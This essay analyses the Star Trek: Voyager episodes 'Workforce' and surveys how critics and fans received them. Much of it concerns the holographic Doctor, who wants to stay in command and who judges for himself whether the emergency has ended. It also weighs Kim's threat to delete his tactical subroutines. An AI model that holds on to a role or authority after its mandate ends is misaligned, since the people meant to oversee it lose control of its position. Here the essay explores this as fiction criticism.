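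Kim thought of the trick, and the Doctor, despite his two million tactical subroutines, had to ask what it was. But Kim needed a hologram to carry it out. The Doctor doesn't register as a life form, as the salvagers had found, so the ship looks abandoned even with him on the bridge. A human who stayed there to do the talking would have risked revealing that someone was aboard.

All this arguably vindicates Chakotay. Left to themselves, the Doctor and Kim took turns, and whoever had a plan led. But they were lucky never to have two plans at once. If the Doctor had wanted to run while Kim wanted to launch the pods, there would still have been nobody to decide. Even Torres's return doesn't settle who is in charge. As chief engineer she is senior to an ensign, but she has only just stopped being a patient, and Kim keeps giving the orders.

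### Who decides that the emergency is over?

Around the time of the false call, the Doctor tells Kim that he wants to keep his emergency post on the bridge after the rescue. He wants Kim to program a new EMH to run sickbay in his place. Green places this conversation after Chakotay's message, while TrekCore has the two arguing about it when the message arrives.

By then the emergency had arguably ended twice, first when the Doctor vented the radiation and again when Chakotay came aboard. Janeway had activated the command programming, but she was on Quarra and didn't know she was a captain. Chakotay could have switched it off but didn't, perhaps because it was useful. That left the Doctor to decide whether the emergency was over, and he was the wrong person to decide because he liked the job and would lose it if he said yes. Janeway could have avoided this by telling him that his command would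 end when a senior officer returned. To his credit, he asked for the post and didn't try to seize it. But he asked Kim, who may have been able to write the program but had no power to appoint a captain.

With this request, he also concedes a point to Janeway. He had once assured her that he could manage sickbay and command together, and now he wants somebody else to do the medicine. DeCandido thinks he was already neglecting it, and cites Kim's stomach. That is thin evidence, because the Doctor was also repairing the engines at the time, on Chakotay's orders. The attack at the end of Part I is a better test. The ship needed its tactician just when Torres needed a sedative, and he managed both only because sedating her was quick. A patient who was bleeding to death would have forced him to choose, however fast he could think.

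Afterwards, with the ship hidden in its crater, the Doctor could practise medicine without interruption. He found that the Quarren had altered Torres's memories very selectively, planned a course of treatments, and warned Neelix not to push her to remember too quickly. Neelix showed her around the ship between sessions. It is hard to imagine the Doctor doing such slow, attentive work between battles.

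A second program would solve the problem of the Doctor having to be in two places at once, but a new EMH would lack his seven years of experience with these patients. Kim might also fail to create one. When he tried to make a replacement in the fourth-season episode "Message in a Bottle", the new hologram recited an anatomy textbook and then broke down.

A second doctor would not solve the other problem, that the two jobs can require opposite decisions about the same person. A physician is supposed to do his best for each patient, while a captain may have to send one of them into danger to save the rest. The Doctor once had a breakdown because he had to choose which of two patients to save, and a captain can expect to face choices like that again.

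After Voyager beams up well over a hundred people with altered memories, the Doctor has to treat them because he is the one who has worked out how to restore their memories. According to TrekCore, he does this while he, Kim and Neelix also confer with Yerid and the Quarren ambassador about undoing the conspiracy, so for a short time he is doing two jobs again. Then Janeway recovers and resumes command, apparently without anyone formally relieving him. He and Kim start to leave the briefing room at the same moment, and each insists that the other go first. DeCandido describes them finally smiling and walking out together.

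## How critics and fans received the episodes

Reviewers in 2001 mostly liked "Workforce" and tended to prefer Part I. Jamahl Epsicokhan of Jammer's Reviews gave Part I 3.5 stars out of 4 and Part II 3. He compared the plot's movement to that of the police drama *Law & Order*, as high praise, but found the ending too routine. Amy (2001), in *'WorkForce II' Reviews*, a roundup for the news site TrekToday, reported a general consensus that Part II was reasonable, maybe a bit dull, and not as good as Part I. Scores in Amy's roundups ranged from 3 out of 5 (Jason Bates, IGN) to 8.5, apparently out of 10 (Jacqueline Bundy, *Trekker Newsletter*).

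Michelle Erica Green's reviews were the least favorable. TrekToday dates its copies to January 2004, but Amy quoted the second review on 2 March 2001, two days after the broadcast. Green praised the directing and the guest actors but called the story "ridiculously inconsequential". The crew had been under mind control several times before, and she learned almost nothing new about them. She thought long-time viewers could skip both parts without missing anything.

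### Better than Janeway?

Green (2004) did enjoy the Doctor. In *Workforce, Part One*, she called Robert Picardo "delightful" in the role and said she wouldn't mind if the Doctor stayed in charge for the rest of the journey. After Part II she was firmer: "I'm with the ECH: program another doctor and let him get Voyager home." She conceded that he had gaps in his programming, but thought he took suggestions from junior officers more gracefully than Janeway did.

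Others also praised the Doctor while criticizing Janeway. David Sluss, whose review of Part I Amy excerpted, gave the episode a 7 and noted the Doctor's "alarming megalomania" but found him "pretty damned effective" as a commander. He joked that Janeway seemed programmed to wait until the shields were down to 50 per cent before firing. More than twenty years later, Kent Hall, a reader commenting on DeCandido's rewatch, made the same complaint about her and called the Doctor a far better captain tactically. The Doctor is less trigger-happy than these comments suggest, since by his own account he hailed the salvagers before he shot at them.

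O. Deus of the fan site TrekWeb went further. In a review that Amy quotes, he listed risks the story had taken successfully, including letting the ECH show that Voyager "would have done just as well without [Janeway]". This is generous to the Doctor. He was in sole command for a few days, served under Chakotay for some of the rest, and could not get the crew back until Janeway cut the power to the planet's shield. He did keep the ship out of enemy hands without her, a smaller but still important achievement.

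Bonnie Malmat, who reviewed for the site Section 31 as T'Bonz, gave Part I 8 out of 10 but listed the Doctor's attitude to Kim under "the bad". She found his arrogance annoying and thought the bickering detracted from the story (Amy, 2001, *First 'Workforce I' Reviews*).

### Later verdicts

The story's reputation has held up fairly well. Syfy Wire placed it eighth among Bryan Fuller's *Star Trek* episodes in 2016, and DeCandido gave each part 9 in 2021. The second 9 is a little odd, because he wrote in the same review that the story "isn't a great two-parter by any stretch", only a good one. He liked the detective work and that no single person saves everyone. One reader, chadefallstar, was surprised by the score and called the story almost the dictionary definition of "beige".

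Ex Astris Scientia's *Star Trek Voyager (VOY) Season 7 Reviews* rated "Workforce" 7 and called it the most exciting episode in a while, with perhaps the best visual effects of the whole series. Dylan Roth, in an undated column for the website Deadshirt, thought it forgettable and couldn't see why the producers had given two hours to a story that wasn't "particularly special". The most recent reassessment, *DVD, Voyager S7 (Workforce) (2)*, is from March 2026 and covers Part I. Its writer remembered not liking the episode much but now found it pretty good, mainly because Chakotay, Neelix, Torres and Kim get more to do than usual.

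### A story about work

Most reviewers spend far more time on Quarra than on Voyager. In the announcement for its September 2025 episode *Workforce*, the podcast Mission Log asks whether the planet is "an alien utopia, or forced labor". The announcement mentions Janeway's pay, hours and romance, but not the Doctor.

Several reviewers noticed a line in Part II, when Chakotay suggests to Janeway that she seems happy and she answers that she has a good job. Epsicokhan found it funny that this was the first thing she thought of, and added that it "sounds kind of like America". DeCandido sees the story as a strong criticism of a culture in which work is everything. He recalls his ex-wife's colleagues at an investment bank, who worked ten to twelve hours a day and went home to undecorated flats with hardly any food in the fridge.

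Two readers on Reactor, the site that carries DeCandido's reviews, objected that Starfleet is no different. Crusader75 described its officers as workaholics who have passed tests designed to weed out anyone else, and said Janeway's usual job is simply more prestigious than her job at the plant. Devin Clancy noted that the crew have lived at their workplace for more than six years, often wear their uniforms off duty and spend their free time with colleagues. Even the former Maquis, who never wanted to join Starfleet, mostly seem content with this.

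This is a good objection to DeCandido's reading. If Quarra's fault is that people there live for their jobs, then Janeway is worse off on Voyager. On Quarra, she goes home in the evening and has a partner. On the ship, she turns down a future with Jaffen because a captain shouldn't have a relationship with a member of her crew. But the objection doesn't account for the fact that Janeway chose Starfleet, while she was kidnapped and drugged to keep her on Quarra.

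O. Deus concentrated on the coercion. In the review of Part I that Amy quotes, he compared the Quarren to the Borg, who also strip people of their identities and insist this is for their own good. He thought the Quarren might be more disturbing because they "lack the excuse of being a cybernetic collective" and act from petty, recognisable motives. He hoped Part II would focus on the system rather than individual villains. It largely blames Kadan and a few associates, but he liked it anyway.

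Darren Mooney of The M0vie Blog connects the story to a debate of the time over visas for skilled foreign workers. Quarra lacks skilled workers in particular, and American technology companies said the United States did too. In May 2000, President Clinton asked Congress to allow 200,000 visas a year for such workers, when the legal limit for 2001 was 107,500. Mooney thinks *Voyager* often treated immigrants as a threat, but here the heroes are the immigrants, so the audience sees exploitation from their side. He finds an even closer match in later reports that employers in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates recruited foreign workers with false promises and kept their passports. He compares the shield around Quarra to a confiscated passport, though the comparison is loose, since a shield can also keep hostile ships from beaming people down.

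Some viewers doubt that the story can be about real labour. One commenter on Jammer's Reviews argued that the plot represents nothing real, because no country kidnaps and brainwashes people to fill vacancies. Another cited human trafficking, in which the control is financial rather than chemical but the forced labour is much the same. A third argued that the scheme made business sense. If a shortage has doubled the wage for a job from $40,000 a year to $80,000, and kidnappers charge $10,000 for a worker who will accept the old wage, the employer saves $40,000 a year and recovers the fee in three months. This calculation leaves out the cost of Kadan's operations and the regular injections, but it answers Epsicokhan's doubt that hiring armed starships could ever be profitable.

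### Who they are without the ship

Reviewers also disagreed about what the altered memories reveal. Green couldn't bear the cheerful Janeway who takes orders from Seven of Nine and giggles at Jaffen's jokes. She contrasted this Janeway with Jean-Luc Picard of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who still behaves like a captain after losing his memory in "Conundrum".

Roth also uses "Conundrum" to make a more general criticism. In that episode, the characters all lose the same thing, their life experiences, so whatever is left shows what each person is like underneath. On Quarra, the treatment affects each of them differently. Paris is much the same except for his space sickness, while Tuvok has lost his self-control and Janeway her ambition. Viewers cannot tell which changes come from the person and which from Kadan. Ex Astris Scientia, by contrast, thinks their personalities stay essentially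 the same, so the story shows how they might have turned out in other circumstances. This reading works for Tuvok, who has forgotten his Vulcan discipline, but is harder to defend for Janeway. She asks Chakotay why she would want more responsibility, and the story never establishes whether she is a tired captain speaking freely or a patient repeating what suits the plant. A Reactor reader called wildfyrewarning had hoped for the first explanation and was disappointed when the script dropped the idea.

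On The M0vie Blog, Mooney values the story chiefly as a false homecoming. The series finale ends as the ship approaches Earth, without showing the crew's life there, but "Workforce" shows them with flats, evenings out and new relationships. Mooney compares them to the sailors in the *Odyssey* who eat the lotus fruit and no longer want to leave, until their shipmates drag them back on board. Janeway has to give up a comfortable imitation of home to reach the real one. Replying to a reader, he ranked the two parts as the strongest of the season "by some margin", but still not great, with poor pacing and a muddled metaphor.

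The homecoming reading depends on Janeway giving up something she valued, and viewers disagree about whether she did. Epsicokhan thought her last line to Chakotay, that she isn't sorry he came, showed too little ambivalence, and one commenter on his site said it ripped the heart out of the episode. Another commenter noticed that Kate Mulgrew, who plays Janeway, looks suddenly sad as she turns away after giving the order to resume course. On that view, Janeway is hiding her feelings from the bridge crew.

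### The Doctor or Harry Kim?

Reviewers usually give the quarrel over command a few sentences and treat it as comic relief. Epsicokhan found it "amusing, albeit hopelessly petty", and thought the pettiness suited both characters. DeCandido called the scenes aboard ship "comedy gold", though he objected to Chakotay's order, and credited the actors with not overplaying the rivalry.

Individual viewers have taken it more seriously, and they disagree. One commenter on Jammer's Reviews was sad that nobody had mentioned Kim, who "was essentially the captain" and saved everyone. Another complained that Kim spent most of his time criticising the Doctor's "rather ingenious" decisions. A third thought the two of them running the ship could have filled an hour by itself. Matt Brady, on Reactor, hated the writing for both characters. Another reader there, cap-mjb, felt the writers hadn't known how to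 finish the power struggle and had settled for an awkward "They were both right".

Commenting on DeCandido's review of Part I, DanteHopkins argued that Kim should be in charge because the ECH exists to command the ship when no other officers are available, and Kim is an available officer. This is a better case than Kim makes for himself. Ekblad, another reader, thought that Chakotay had already decided that Kim was in charge, and that "work it out" only meant that Kim and the Doctor should stop quarrelling. But he admitted that the Doctor takes the captain's chair afterwards, which counts against his interpretation.

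Kim's threat to delete the Doctor's tactical subroutines also started an argument on Jammer's Reviews. One viewer asked whether Kim had "basically" threatened murder, and said an officer who spoke like that to a human would be in serious trouble. Another replied that Kim was only threatening to demote the Doctor to ship's physician. The reply is more accurate, because the Doctor would survive with his memories and personality intact. But unlike a demoted officer, he would lose the skills he had learned, which are what Kadan leaves people with when he takes their memories.

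Two critics think the story treats the Doctor unfairly. Roth titles this part of his column "Emergency Double-Standard Hologram" and calls Kim a "privileged bully" for dismissing the Doctor's wish to stay on the bridge. He points out that Data, an android, was second officer of the Federation's flagship when Voyager set out, so an artificial commander was not a ridiculous idea. The precedent only partly supports the Doctor's case, because Data, unlike the Doctor, was an officer.

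On The M0vie Blog, Mooney focuses on how Kim turns the Doctor down. When the Doctor calls himself a skilled officer, Kim answers that the skill "was programmed into you". He adds that once the Doctor is back to his old self, he will be happy as a full-time doctor again. Mooney finds this disheartening. The crew are discovering that they don't belong in the jobs somebody else chose for them, and the Doctor feels the same about his, yet the story seems to treat his return to sickbay as the right outcome. Kim sounds a little like Kadan, who also believes that the right adjustment makes people content with their work.

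Kim's argument is weak, because the Doctor's surgical skill was also programmed into him and Kim still goes to him with a stomach ache. Mooney believes the climax proves Kim right, because the Doctor finds "nothing relevant" in his tactical database and Kim has to improvise. But the Doctor had improvised well enough when he was alone, and Kim's trick needed a hologram on the bridge. Roth's description of the ending, in which the two learn to respect each other's abilities, fits these events better.

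It also leaves the Doctor's request unanswered, and Roth notes that the Doctor never gets to pursue his ambition before the series ends. *DVD, Voyager S7 (Workforce) (2)* predicted in 2010 that any series set after *Voyager* would deal with holograms in command, and complained in 2026 that none had.
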